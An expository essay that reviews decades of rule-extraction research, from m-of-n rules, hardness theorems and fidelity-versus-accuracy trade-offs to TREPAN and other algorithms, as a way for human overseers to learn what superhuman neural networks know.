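# Lessons from decades of rule extraction for transferring superhuman model knowledge to human overseers

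## What rule extraction is, and why overseers might want what a model knows

Rule extraction is the branch of machine learning research that produces rules, decision trees, automata or short programs describing what a trained neural network does. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988. It describes a busy 1990s, then a decline and a recent revival.

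The field bears on a problem that has grown since then, which is how to oversee superhuman systems. A superhuman system performs a given task better than the best people, but a human overseer is still responsible for judging its outputs, predicting its behaviour or noticing when it goes wrong. One proposed remedy is to teach the overseer what the system knows. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) already suggested a form of this in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report to the US Army. They wanted to build software that would tutor human experts in subjects too complex for anyone to master unaided. They thought it dangerous to automate functions such as air-traffic control without rules that both computers and people could interpret.

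Donald Michie, the British AI pioneer who led that project, had already described a case of the kind he feared. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) recount how the Dutch steel company Estel Hoogovens installed a highly automated rolling mill in 1975 and saw output fall. The operators did not understand the control theory behind the computer's programs. They stood back, intervened late and sometimes left the control posts empty. According to van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, the operators were at first tempted to step in while the computer was running the line with the superior accuracy its designers intended. After learning to leave it alone, they failed to step in when they should have. Both accounts go back to *New Scientist*. Ignorance of the control theory was probably not the only cause, because the new mill also enclosed the steel strip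 so that the operators could not see it. Still, an overseer who cannot tell a clever move from a malfunction can be expected to make both errors, stepping in needlessly and failing to step in when necessary.

### A network, a rule and a tree

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the units after it. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers in a set of examples reasonably well. The result is a list of numbers, often a very long one, from which a person can learn little about why the network gives one answer rather than another.

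A simple example is a single unit that controls the alarm on a pump. It receives three yes/no inputs: high vibration, high temperature and low pressure. Training has set their weights to 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and the alarm sounds when the weights of the conditions present add up to more than 3. No single weight reaches 3, but any two add up to more than 3, so one rule describes the unit completely: the alarm sounds if at least two of the three conditions hold. Researchers call this an m-of-n rule, here with m = 2 and n = 3.

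Ordinary if-then rules take three lines to express the same behaviour, one for each pair of conditions (for example, "if vibration is high and temperature is high, then sound the alarm"). A decision tree expresses it as a series of questions, starting with whether vibration is high. If it is, either of the other conditions is enough to sound the alarm. If not, both are needed.

Now suppose an engineer finds this too long and keeps only the first if-then line, the one about vibration and temperature. Suppose too that the network has learned something false, because high temperature with low pressure and no vibration is in fact harmless. With one condition or none, no alarm sounds and the pump is fine. The other four combinations look like this:

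| Conditions present | Sum of weights | Network | Short rule | Pump really failing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration, temperature | 4.0 | Alarm | Alarm | Yes |
| Vibration, pressure | 4.1 | Alarm | No alarm | Yes |
| Temperature, pressure | 3.9 | Alarm | No alarm | No |
| All three | 6.0 | Alarm | Alarm | Yes |

### Four ways to grade the rules

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the four quality criteria that later reviews still use: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility.

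Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules give the same answer as the network. The engineer's short rule agrees with the network on six of the eight combinations, so its fidelity is 75%. Accuracy is the share of cases on which the answer is right. The short rule and the network each get seven of the eight combinations right, but they miss different ones. The two criteria can conflict, because a rule set that copies the network perfectly also copies its mistakes.

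Rule extraction is consistent when the rules extracted after different training sessions of a network classify the test examples alike, a criterion restated in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019). If they do not, the rules may reflect chance features of one training run more than the task, and a person who memorises them would then be learning about that run.

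Comprehensibility, how well people can understand and apply a description, is the hardest to measure. Researchers mostly estimate it by size: the number of rules, the number of conditions per rule, or the average number of tests a decision tree applies before reaching an answer. But size can mislead when trees split on weighted sums of several inputs instead of one input at a time. Włodzisław Duch observes in *Understanding the data* that for some data such trees are smaller but harder to understand.

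A more direct measure of comprehensibility requires testing people. *Ultra-strong machine learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) has people study a rule set briefly, put it away and classify new cases, and defines the rule set's comprehensibility for that population as their mean accuracy. Study time counts separately. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) sets out the definition in full. Under this definition, a rule set that engineers find clear may be incomprehensible to nurses, which seems right.

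Researchers don't always use these terms as defined here. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that "fidelity" in the literature often means agreement with the training data rather than with the network. It uses "consistent" for a different property, that at least one network could obey all the rules at once. Readers therefore need to check what a published fidelity figure measures before relying on it. Even a properly measured figure covers only the test cases, and an overseer may care most about inputs unlike any of them.

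None of the four criteria isolates the part of a network's knowledge that people could not have obtained more cheaply. Researchers can always train a readable model, such as an ordinary decision tree, directly on the data without any network. The useful quantity is how much of the network's lead over that model the extracted rules keep, or the share of the advantage recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy of rules} - \text{accuracy of best readable model}}{\text{accuracy of network} - \text{accuracy of best readable model}}$$

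The purpose of extracting rules from a superhuman system is to recover its advantage. If the network scores 90%, the best ordinary tree 80% and the extracted rules 84%, the rules have recovered 40% of the network's advantage over the tree. The same rules could easily have a fidelity (rate of agreement with the network) above 85%, because most of the cases it counts are easy ones on which all three agree.

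### Reading the weights or asking questions

Andrews and colleagues also sorted extraction methods by how far they look inside the network.

Decompositional methods use a network's weights to turn each unit into one or a few rules, then chain these together from inputs to outputs. One early algorithm, SUBSET, looks for every combination of incoming weights large enough to switch a unit on, which is how one would find the pump rule by hand. Three inputs give only eight combinations to check, but thirty give more than a billion, so practical versions limit the number of conditions or start from the largest weights. A related method groups similar weights and replaces each with its group's average. On the pump unit, it would change 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 to 2.0 each and find "two of three" directly. Thrun, who developed a rival method in the mid-1990s, pointed out that such techniques depend on sparse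 connections and on units that are either on or off, and that some researchers used special training procedures or architectures to get such networks. Success on networks built for extraction is weaker evidence that these methods would work on networks built only to perform well.

Pedagogical methods feed inputs to a network, record its outputs and fit rules to the results, without examining the network's internals. The name refers to teaching another algorithm, not a person. The best-known early example is TREPAN, introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995). It uses queries to a network to grow a decision tree that approximates the network. In an ordinary decision tree, each split leaves fewer examples for later splits, but TREPAN can have the network label new ones. Duch notes that it considers more than 1,000 cases before choosing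 a split. Because the method needs only outputs, it works on any model, but it learns only about the regions it queries.

Eclectic methods mix the two. According to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), Andrews and colleagues call a technique eclectic if it uses knowledge of the network's architecture or weights to help a symbolic learning algorithm. DEDEC, for example, ranks the inputs by importance using their weights, then passes the important ones to an ordinary rule learner.

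### Michie's three grades and the human window

After rules are written down, people still have to learn them. Michie (1988) separated these steps by classifying learning systems as weak, strong or ultra-strong. A weak system improves its predictions as it receives more data. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) stress in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* that "weak" does not imply poor performance, so a program that beats every human player can be weak in this sense. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong system teaches its findings to a person, who then performs better than they would have by studying the data alone.

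Successful rule extraction moves a network from the weak grade to the strong one. Testing for the third grade requires an experiment. People who improve after reading machine-made rules may just have had more practice, so a fair test compares them with people who studied the same examples without the rules. Here, "transfer" means the measured improvement over that comparison group on new cases. Transfer can be negative. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that one kind of machine-learned theory left people significantly worse at a simple game than people who had taught themselves. The field long neglected such experiments, perhaps because they are laborious. Muggleton and colleagues recount that definitions of machine learning from the 1990s dropped comprehensibility and kept predictive accuracy, which was easier to measure.

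Michie gave a reason to expect trouble at the third grade in 1982, six years before he named it. His idea of the "human window" came from chess endgames. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed a table for king and queen against king and rook, with about four million positions and the best move in each. Van Emden and Vellino remark that anyone could use it like a telephone directory, but an entry doesn't explain why its move is good. The opposite extreme is a program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every continuation to the end. A person can read and check that program but can't carry it out, because short-term memory fails after a few moves. Descriptions between these extremes group positions into classes, or break the ending into stages with goals such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The human window is the part of this range where a person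 can both understand a description and execute it.

Michie and Johnston define the same window by human capacity. The description must fit in a person's memory and require no more calculation than a brain can manage. They estimate that the brain can make roughly 18 mental discriminations a second and hold seven items in short-term memory, and they allow for errors of about 50%. Thompson's table would exceed human capacity even if the error were much larger.

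Some tasks may have no such window, and Michie treated this as a question to research task by task. He and Johnston acknowledged that a system redesigned to fit the window would perform worse, but thought the loss was acceptable because machines keep getting cheaper and people do not. That trade-off is reasonable for a rolling mill, but less so when the aim is to give people the knowledge that makes a system superhuman, since the redesign may remove exactly that knowledge.

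Researchers also disagree about whether rule extraction can work even in principle. Michie and Johnston held that some computations cannot be explained and that adding a friendly layer on top does not help, which they compared to giving the people of Dover telescopes so that they could see the Eiffel Tower. They thought the machine itself had to hold its knowledge in human concepts. Baskar and colleagues read Michie's later scheme more generously, as allowing any internal representation provided that what the system communicates falls inside the human window. Extracting rules after training depends on the second view being right.

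### Describing, teaching and overseeing

Describing a model, teaching a person and overseeing a model are three different achievements, and it is possible to manage one without the others, though much writing on the subject conflates them. In the pump example, an operator who has memorised the two-of-three rule has a perfect description of the network. They can predict every alarm, including the false one, but have no way of knowing that it is false. An operator who has learned how pumps fail will recognise the false alarm when it sounds, but would not have predicted it.

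Baskar and colleagues discuss a medical case that shows another difference between overseeing a model and learning from it. A program classified a chest X-ray as "not Covid" and listed its reasons, among them a low probability of air-space opacification (cloudy patches in the lung). A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out a patch in the right upper lobe consistent with Covid. Baskar and colleagues count such an objection as a sign that the explanation was intelligible, and treat improvement in the person's own performance as a different sign. The exchange worked as oversight, and the radiologist didn't need to learn anything from the program because they already knew more than it did about the case. An overseer of a superhuman system lacks that knowledge.

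Different kinds of evidence bear on each achievement. Proofs can establish that no method will turn certain networks into a short, equivalent set of rules, though the networks people actually train may be easier to describe than the worst case. Benchmarks measure the fidelity, accuracy and size of rules for real networks, but involve no readers. Controlled experiments with readers and learners can isolate the effect of a description on a person, usually on tasks small enough to teach in a laboratory. Case studies can include top experts, such as the chess grandmasters who studied concepts taken from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. They can show that transfer is possible but not how often it fails, since failures are reported less often. Records of whole populations of players before and after a superhuman program became available cover thousands of people over years,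 but training habits and much else also changed during that time. All of this evidence concerns description or teaching, whereas evidence about oversight has to come from scoring people on how well they supervise a model.

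## What theory says about compressing a network into rules

Researchers developed rule extraction algorithms for about a decade before they had much theory. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) were still asking for a consistent theoretical basis for what had been "a disparate collection of empirical results". One of them, Mostefa Golea, had supplied an early part of that basis in 1996. According to Zhou's summary in *Rule Extraction* (2004), Golea showed that in many cases, extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard, and so is learning rules directly from the data.

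### What exactly is hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many scheduling and routing problems for which decades of effort have found none. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem. Golea's result therefore concerns computing time and leaves open whether a short set of rules exists. Learning from data is also hard, so the difficulty can't come entirely from going through a network.

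A much later theorem makes the difficulty more precise. In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) consider an algorithm that may query a function on any input, as TREPAN queries a network. Some decision tree of a known size computes the function exactly, and the algorithm has to find a tree of that size that agrees with the function on all but a small, fixed share of cases. This is NP-hard, even if the algorithm receives the whole function in advance as a larger decision tree. The difficulty here therefore does not come from opacity, since shrinking a tree that anyone can read is also hard.

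Koch and colleagues start their proof from a known hard problem, which can be pictured as placing as few guards as possible in towns so that every road has a guard on at least one end. They build a function with one yes/no input per town, which returns "yes" when exactly two towns are switched on and a road joins them. A tree for this function can begin by checking the guarded towns, because if all of them are off, no road has both ends on and the answer is "no". A map that needs few guards therefore allows a small tree. They also prove that a map that needs many guards forces a large tree, using an enlarged version of the function to keep the two cases clearly apart. A fast way to find the smallest tree would therefore also solve the guard problem quickly. According to *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024), the task remains hard even if the tree may exceed the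 smallest one by any constant factor.

Checking rules is also hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* proves that deciding whether a given rule always holds for a network is co-NP-complete, for both if-then and m-of-n rules. A single counterexample refutes a rule, but confirming that a rule holds may require a nearly exhaustive search. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) shows that finding a smallest explanation for a single answer is NP-hard for neural networks, and also for readable formats like decision lists and random forests.

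### Why the worst case does not settle typical cases

All these theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every function, including functions designed to encode a guard problem, and nobody trains a network to compute those. Training is also hard in the worst case, yet engineers train networks with far more than two hidden units every day. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest that deciding whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete.

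The difficulty of finding a small tree also depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. Koch and colleagues point out that an algorithm from 2022 finds small trees in almost polynomial time if every combination of inputs is equally likely. Real inputs such as X-rays or chess positions are far from that, so neither this algorithm nor the hardness theorem establishes how hard typical cases are.

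Looking inside the network can also help. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) assumes that a network has learned a small decision tree and that each of the tree's intermediate steps can be read from a weighted sum of the units' outputs. For a step such as "input 7 is on and input 12 is off", the sum equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. Under these assumptions, an algorithm can find the steps and assemble the tree in polynomial time, although the tree must also be fairly shallow if the inputs are not uniformly distributed.

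Boix-Adserà tested this on random trees of depth two to five over 100 yes/no inputs, training a network on examples from each tree and then trying to recover the tree from the network. At depth five, with the widest search, four of the five recovered trees were correct on all inputs to two decimal places, and the fifth was correct on 97%. The search examined about 0.02% of the possible steps. This is good evidence that typical extraction can be far easier than the worst case, but only for networks that have a small tree to find, which Boix-Adserà does not expect of networks in general.

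Another way to avoid the hardness is to ask for less than a full description. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm that picks out a few features of one input that largely determine the model's answer, even if a tree for the whole model would be intractably large. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) gives a method for finding one small set of features that best determines a model's answers across all inputs. The method needs only queries, and its running time grows moderately with the number of features but steeply with the number it may select. It assumes that the features vary independently, which is false for the positions of chess pieces on a board. It also identifies which features matter without giving the rule that connects them, and that rule is the most important thing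 to teach.

### The same rule in different languages

Even with unlimited computing time, a description may be too long to read, and its length depends on the language. Take a unit that fires when at least five of ten conditions hold. As an m-of-n rule this is one line. In plain if-then rules it needs a separate line for every set of five conditions, and there are

$$\binom{10}{5} = \frac{10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 252$$

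such sets. A decision tree that tests one condition at a time needs 462 endpoints, whatever order it asks in. Doubling the problem to 10 of 20 leaves the m-of-n rule at one line but raises the number of if-then rules to 184,756.

Published complexity scores also have this dependence. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) scores an m-of-n rule by the total number of conditions in its if-then form, so 5-of-10 scores 5 × 252 = 1,260. The method picks rules by trading this score off against error. If the penalty for complexity is large enough, it picks a rule that has a single condition or always gives the same answer. Such a penalty counts heavily against "at least five of ten", which a person could learn in seconds.

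A limit on rule length has a similar effect. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes an earlier algorithm that runs in polynomial time only if the rules have a fixed maximum length. Thirty yes/no inputs allow about 206 trillion combinations of conditions, but only 34,280 of these have three conditions or fewer. However, a combination needs at least five conditions to guarantee that the 5-of-10 unit fires. An algorithm with a limit of four would therefore find no valid rule for when it fires, although a very simple one exists.

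Some simple functions are also hard to express as m-of-n rules. For example, no single m-of-n rule can describe a unit that fires when an odd number of its ten inputs are on. The if-then form takes 512 rules of ten conditions each, though the English description takes half a sentence. When extraction yields thousands of rules, the network may have learned something complicated, or the rule language may lack a concise way to express something simple. We can't tell which from the size of the output alone.

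### An exact copy that is too large to read

Many modern networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Such a network can be hard to understand, but converting it exactly into rules is straightforward in principle. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, only multiplication and addition remain, so the network reduces to one linear formula and each pattern gives one rule.

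Take a network with inputs x and y and two hidden units. One computes x + y − 1 and the other x − y, and each passes on only positive values. The network answers "yes" if the first unit's output minus twice the second's is greater than zero. There are four patterns:

| First unit | Second unit | Final sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | No |
| Off | On | −2(x − y) | No |
| On | Off | x + y − 1 | Yes |
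| On | On | 3y − x − 1 | Yes if 3y > x + 1 |

These four lines reproduce the network perfectly. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) automates the procedure with an algorithm called EC-DT, which goes through the network layer by layer and builds a tree that branches on whether each unit is on.

But every hidden unit can double the number of patterns, so thirty units allow up to about a billion. Many of these patterns are geometrically impossible. If the thirty units sit in one layer and read only two inputs, each unit corresponds to a line across a plane, and thirty lines divide a plane into at most 466 pieces. With ten inputs, the maximum is already about 53 million. Training may leave a network with far fewer, but networks in current use have vastly more than thirty units. Even a single path through the tree can be hard to follow, because each question tests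 a weighted sum that may involve every input. The conversion rewrites the network's arithmetic without condensing it, so a person could not learn the result, just as a person could not learn Thompson's endgame table.

Nguyen and colleagues also offer an alternative that runs an ordinary tree learner on the last hidden layer and then translates the result back into inputs. They found that it produced the most compact trees, while EC-DT preserved fidelity better. Exact conversion thus shows that rules can express everything a ReLU network does, so the practical question is how much must be removed before a person can use them.

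### Zhou's dilemma

What to discard depends on what the rules are for. Zhou noticed that the settings of an algorithm he had helped develop determined whether its rules had high fidelity and moderate accuracy or the reverse. He asked which to prefer.

Suppose a network answers "yes" to a test case whose correct answer is "no". The extracted rules can either match the network's answer, which lowers their accuracy, or give the correct one, which lowers their fidelity. A yes/no task has no third option, so each of the network's errors forces this choice. Rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy. Several researchers had found that extracted rules generalised better than the network they came from, and pushing such rules toward perfect fidelity would make them less accurate.

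Zhou concluded that the field had confused two goals. Rule extraction *using* a network treats the network only as a tool for producing an accurate, readable model, so the rules should not be graded on their fidelity to the network. Rule extraction *for* a network aims to show how that network works, so accuracy should not count. Rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable in this case because they hide its mistakes.

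An overseer may want extraction using the network, which seeks rules that perform the task better, or extraction for the network, which seeks rules that predict what the network will do, including its false alarms. The choice is harder with a superhuman system because when the rules and the system disagree, people often can't tell whether the rules have corrected an error or lost an insight. Such disagreements may be rare. Perfectly correct rules would agree with a 95%-accurate network on 95% of yes/no cases, but the remaining 5% would all be network errors, which the overseer is there to catch.

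Matching outputs is also a limited form of faithfulness. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) distinguishes external fidelity (agreement between two models' answers) from internal fidelity (agreement in how they reach those answers). One rough test of internal fidelity is whether both models rank the inputs in the same order of importance.

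### Fidelity on the cases that matter

High fidelity does guarantee something about accuracy. If the network is right on a case and the rules agree with it, the rules are right too. The rules can therefore be wrong only where the network is wrong or where the two disagree. Adding up those shares gives an upper limit on the rules' errors:

$$1 - \text{accuracy of rules} \;\le\; (1 - \text{accuracy of network}) + (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

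Rearranging gives the bound:

$$\text{accuracy of rules} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy of network} - (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

All three figures must come from the same cases. The bound can be quite loose: for the engineer's short pump rule, it guarantees 87.5% − 25% = 62.5% accuracy, while the rule's real accuracy was 87.5%. Boix-Adserà adds errors in the same way to show that one can chain conversions between kinds of model. The chain can also include a person, so if a network is 95% accurate, the rules have 95% fidelity to it, and a reader applies the rules correctly 90% of the time, the reader's guaranteed accuracy is only 80%.

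A guarantee of this kind can look impressive and still be worthless for teaching. Suppose a model and a person answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions. Both are right on 880, only the model on 70, only the person on 20, and neither on 30. The model is 95% accurate and the person is 90% accurate. They agree on 910 questions, the 880 both get right and the 30 both get wrong, and disagree on the other 90.

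Suppose an extraction algorithm produces rules that copy the person's answers. The person can learn nothing from these rules, even though their fidelity to the model is 91%, which many readers would consider a success. The table compares them with three other possible sets of rules. Its last column shows the share of the advantage recovered, computed with the person in place of the best readable model.

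| Rules | Fidelity, all cases | Fidelity, 90 disagreements | Accuracy | Advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the person | 91% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Copy the model on half the disagreements* | 95.5% | 50% | 92.5% | 50% |
| Copy the model everywhere | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Copy the model except on 90 questions that both get right | 91% | 100% | 86% | −80% |

*This applies to 35 of the 70 questions that only the model gets right and 10 of the 20 that only the person gets right. Where the model and the person agree, these rules give their shared answer.

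In the first three rows, the advantage recovered exactly tracks fidelity on the disagreements, while overall fidelity never falls below 91%. The last row shows that fidelity on the disagreements isn't enough on its own, because rules that get easy cases wrong do harm if people follow them everywhere. Researchers should report both figures, which is easy because they can find disagreements without knowing the right answers. They need enough test cases, since a random sample of 100 would contain only about nine disagreements. They also need to choose which person to compare with the model, because a novice and an expert disagree with it in different places.

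A person who knew exactly when to defer to the model would do better than one who copied it everywhere. They would adopt its answer on the 70 questions and keep their own on the 20, reaching 97%. Gaining the last two percentage points requires recognising the model's errors, which rules that faithfully copy the model do not teach. Comparing the person's answers with the model's would never reveal the 30 questions that both get wrong.

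### Where the mathematics stops short of human learners

None of these results measures how well people learn from the extracted rules. NP-hardness describes how a computer's running time grows with the size of a problem. A slow extraction may be acceptable if it happens once and thousands of people then learn from the rules. An algorithm may also find the smallest tree in a second, but people may still be unable to remember it.

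The accuracy bound assumes that the reader applies rules with a known error rate. Real readers may forget half the rules, or apply them only when they are unsure of their own judgement. They may also do better than the rules, because someone who already knows the subject can notice that a rule is slightly wrong and correct it. The bound gives no way to predict whether either will happen.

Theorists sometimes rely on assumptions about people. Koriche and Bounia prefer small explanations, citing psychological research that suggests people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once. That seems a sensible default, but people can apply a rule such as "at least five of these ten conditions hold" by counting, even though it involves ten variables. The limit probably depends on whether people already have a concept that groups the variables, which varies between a beginner and a grandmaster.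 Boix-Adserà proposes ranking kinds of model by whether one converts efficiently into another, but concedes that users may find one kind more interpretable even where no such ranking exists, and that it is less clear how to build a mathematical theory for those cases.

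## Benchmark results from small networks, 1988 to 2004

The hardness theorems cover only the worst case, so we need experiments to learn how hard ordinary networks are to describe. Researchers ran the first of these experiments between 1988 and about 2004. Their networks were tiny by current standards, typically with one layer of hidden units (units between the inputs and the outputs), and their data sets ranged from about a hundred examples to 20,000. The results are still useful because several studies compared a network, the rules extracted from it and an ordinary readable model on the same test cases, so we can calculate how much of the network's advantage over the readable model the rules recovered.

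### Searching a unit's weights

The oldest family of methods searches each unit's weights for sets of inputs that switch it on. One example is SUBSET, from Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993). El Mekkaoui and colleagues also place Gallant's MACIE system and Fu's KT algorithm in this family. Saito and Nakano's 1988 program for a medical diagnosis network was similar but linked the network's inputs directly to its outputs.

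SUBSET assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off. Each link then carries its whole weight or nothing, so the search needs only the weights and the threshold that their sum must exceed. Take a unit with a threshold of 3 and four inputs, where B, C and D each have a weight of 2 and E has a weight of −2. SUBSET begins with the positive weights. None exceeds 3 alone, but any two add up to 4 and all three add up to 6. It then checks whether negative weights could undo each of these combinations. If E is on, a pair drops to 2 and fails, while the full set drops only to 4 and still succeeds. The result is four rules:

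- B and C are on, and E is off.
- B and D are on, and E is off.
- C and D are on, and E is off.
- B, C and D are all on.

After doing this for every unit, the algorithm chains the rules together from inputs to outputs.

To keep the search manageable, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and, according to *Understanding the data*, considered only conditions present in the training set. They still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik objected to a fixed cap on conditions because some problems need long rules. They instead limited the number of rules, using settings that gave about 300 per task. A tighter limit produced a set of about three dozen rules, small enough to print, but it was only 75% accurate on test cases.

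### Grouping similar weights

The four rules above are equivalent to a single m-of-n rule: the unit is on if at least three of "B is on", "C is on", "D is on" and "E is off" hold. Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's output was full of such patterns, and they designed an algorithm called M-of-N to look for them directly. One of their examples is a unit with seven inputs, three with weights around 6.1 and four with weights around 1.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. The algorithm then works as follows:

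1. Merge the closest weights into groups until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. This leaves one group of three and one of four.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average.
3. Delete groups that make no difference. The four small weights add up to at most 4.4. With one large weight that makes 10.5, which is still too low, and two large weights reach 12.2 without any help. The small group can therefore never change the outcome. The algorithm also deletes any group that turns out not to matter for any training example.
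4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have shifted when units switch on.
5. Write each unit as a weighted count, here "6.1 times the number of the three inputs that are on exceeds 11".
6. Replace the weighted count with plain m-of-n rules if five or fewer are enough. Here one is enough: at least two of the three inputs are on.

A unit with two important groups of inputs can need several rules. Suppose a unit switches on when 5.1 times the number of active inputs among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. It needs three rules, because it switches on when at least two of the first group are active, when at least one of the first and two of the second are active, or when all of the second are active.

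Towell and Shavlik tested SUBSET and M-of-N on two DNA tasks. The first was to recognise promoters, the short sequences that start the expression of a gene, from 53 positive and 53 negative examples. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of stretches of DNA that the cell removes when it makes a protein, from 1,000 examples. SUBSET extracted 322 rules containing 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules containing 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. M-of-N described a promoter network in nine rules. That is about 97% fewer than SUBSET needed, but the gain in readability is smaller, because five of the nine are weighted counts that are tedious to evaluate by hand. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network's 3,000 links.

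On promoters, the short M-of-N rules were statistically as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than SUBSET's rules or those of three learners that worked without a network, so they kept essentially all of the network's advantage. On splice junctions, the network was not measurably more accurate than C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner, so it had no clear advantage to recover.

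The M-of-N rules did slightly better than the network on splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik argue that extraction helped by removing weak links that had adapted to accidents of the training data. They support this with results on artificial problems whose correct rules are known. In all but one condition, the M-of-N rules needed fewer training examples than the network to reach a perfect score.

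Because of this tidying, an overseer who learned the rules would struggle to predict the network's mistakes. On the splice-junction training examples, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 95% of the time when the network was right but only 31% when it was wrong. This is an example of Zhou's dilemma, and it is not visible in the overall fidelity of 93%.

The promoter rules did contain something biologists could learn. The textbook rules that Towell and Shavlik started from required a match at every listed position of the DNA, whereas the extracted rules accept partial matches and identify the positions where a change matters most. The network had also learned to ignore a set of textbook conditions about the twist of the DNA helix. But EITHER, a program that revises rules directly, dropped the same conditions, so this particular lesson could be learned without a network.

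These results depended on Towell and Shavlik building each network from textbook rules. Most of its hidden units therefore had names and meanings before training began, and they assumed that training would not change those meanings much. They list this as a limitation. It would be a serious limitation for a superhuman system, because its most valuable knowledge is by definition missing from the textbooks.

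### Proving rules about the whole network

Thrun designed validity-interval analysis for networks whose hidden units have no individual meaning. He tested a candidate rule by assuming that the network violated it and then looking for a contradiction.

The pump alarm can illustrate this. Its weights are 2.1 for vibration, 1.9 for temperature and 2.0 for pressure, and its threshold is 3, but each input can now take any value from 0 to 1. The candidate rule is that the alarm always sounds when vibration and temperature are both at 1. If the rule were false, the sum could be 3 or less with both inputs at 1. But those two inputs already contribute 4.0 and pressure cannot lower the sum, which proves the rule.

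The same test does not prove the rule that full vibration is enough to trigger the alarm. If vibration is full and the alarm stays silent, the other two inputs can contribute at most 0.9, so temperature must be below about 0.47 and pressure at most 0.45. Both ranges contain possible values, so there is no contradiction. In a larger network, the algorithm passes such ranges forwards and backwards through the layers, narrowing them until one becomes empty or nothing changes. Because it treats each layer separately, it can miss a correct rule, but it never accepts a false one.

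Thrun's algorithm finds each candidate rule by starting with a trivially true one that covers a single exact input. It then widens the rule's ranges a little at a time for as long as the rule can still be proved.

Thrun applied this to a network that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Some rules were impressively general. One needed only upper limits on two of the five joint angles and covered 17.1% of all configurations. But progress slowed quickly:

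| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Each of these rules has perfect fidelity wherever it applies, but the rules became very specific near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where an operator would most need them. Thrun doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, and concluded, "Neural networks are their own best description".

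### Growing a tree from queries

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm sacrifices exactness to produce a small decision tree that usually gives the same answers as the network. It replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers, including its mistakes, and then grows a tree to fit them.

A conventional tree learner finishes one branch before starting the next. TREPAN always expands the node where a split could gain the most agreement with the network. It ranks each node n by

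$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's rate of agreement with the network on those cases. Suppose 40% of cases reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them. That node scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A node that only 10% of cases reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

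When too few training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates extra cases for the network to label. It draws each feature's value at random from the values seen in training, subject to the conditions on the path to that node. Because it draws each feature separately, it ignores correlations between features, and in medical data some of the generated patients may be implausible. Some of the tree's splits may then reflect how the network behaves in situations that never occur.

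TREPAN next finds the best single-feature question and tries to improve it by adding conditions to form an m-of-n question. Each added condition either leaves m the same, which makes the test easier to pass, or raises m by one. For example, "two of A and B" can become "two of A, B and C" or "three of A, B and C". A branch ends when TREPAN is 95% confident that the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the cases there. The tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

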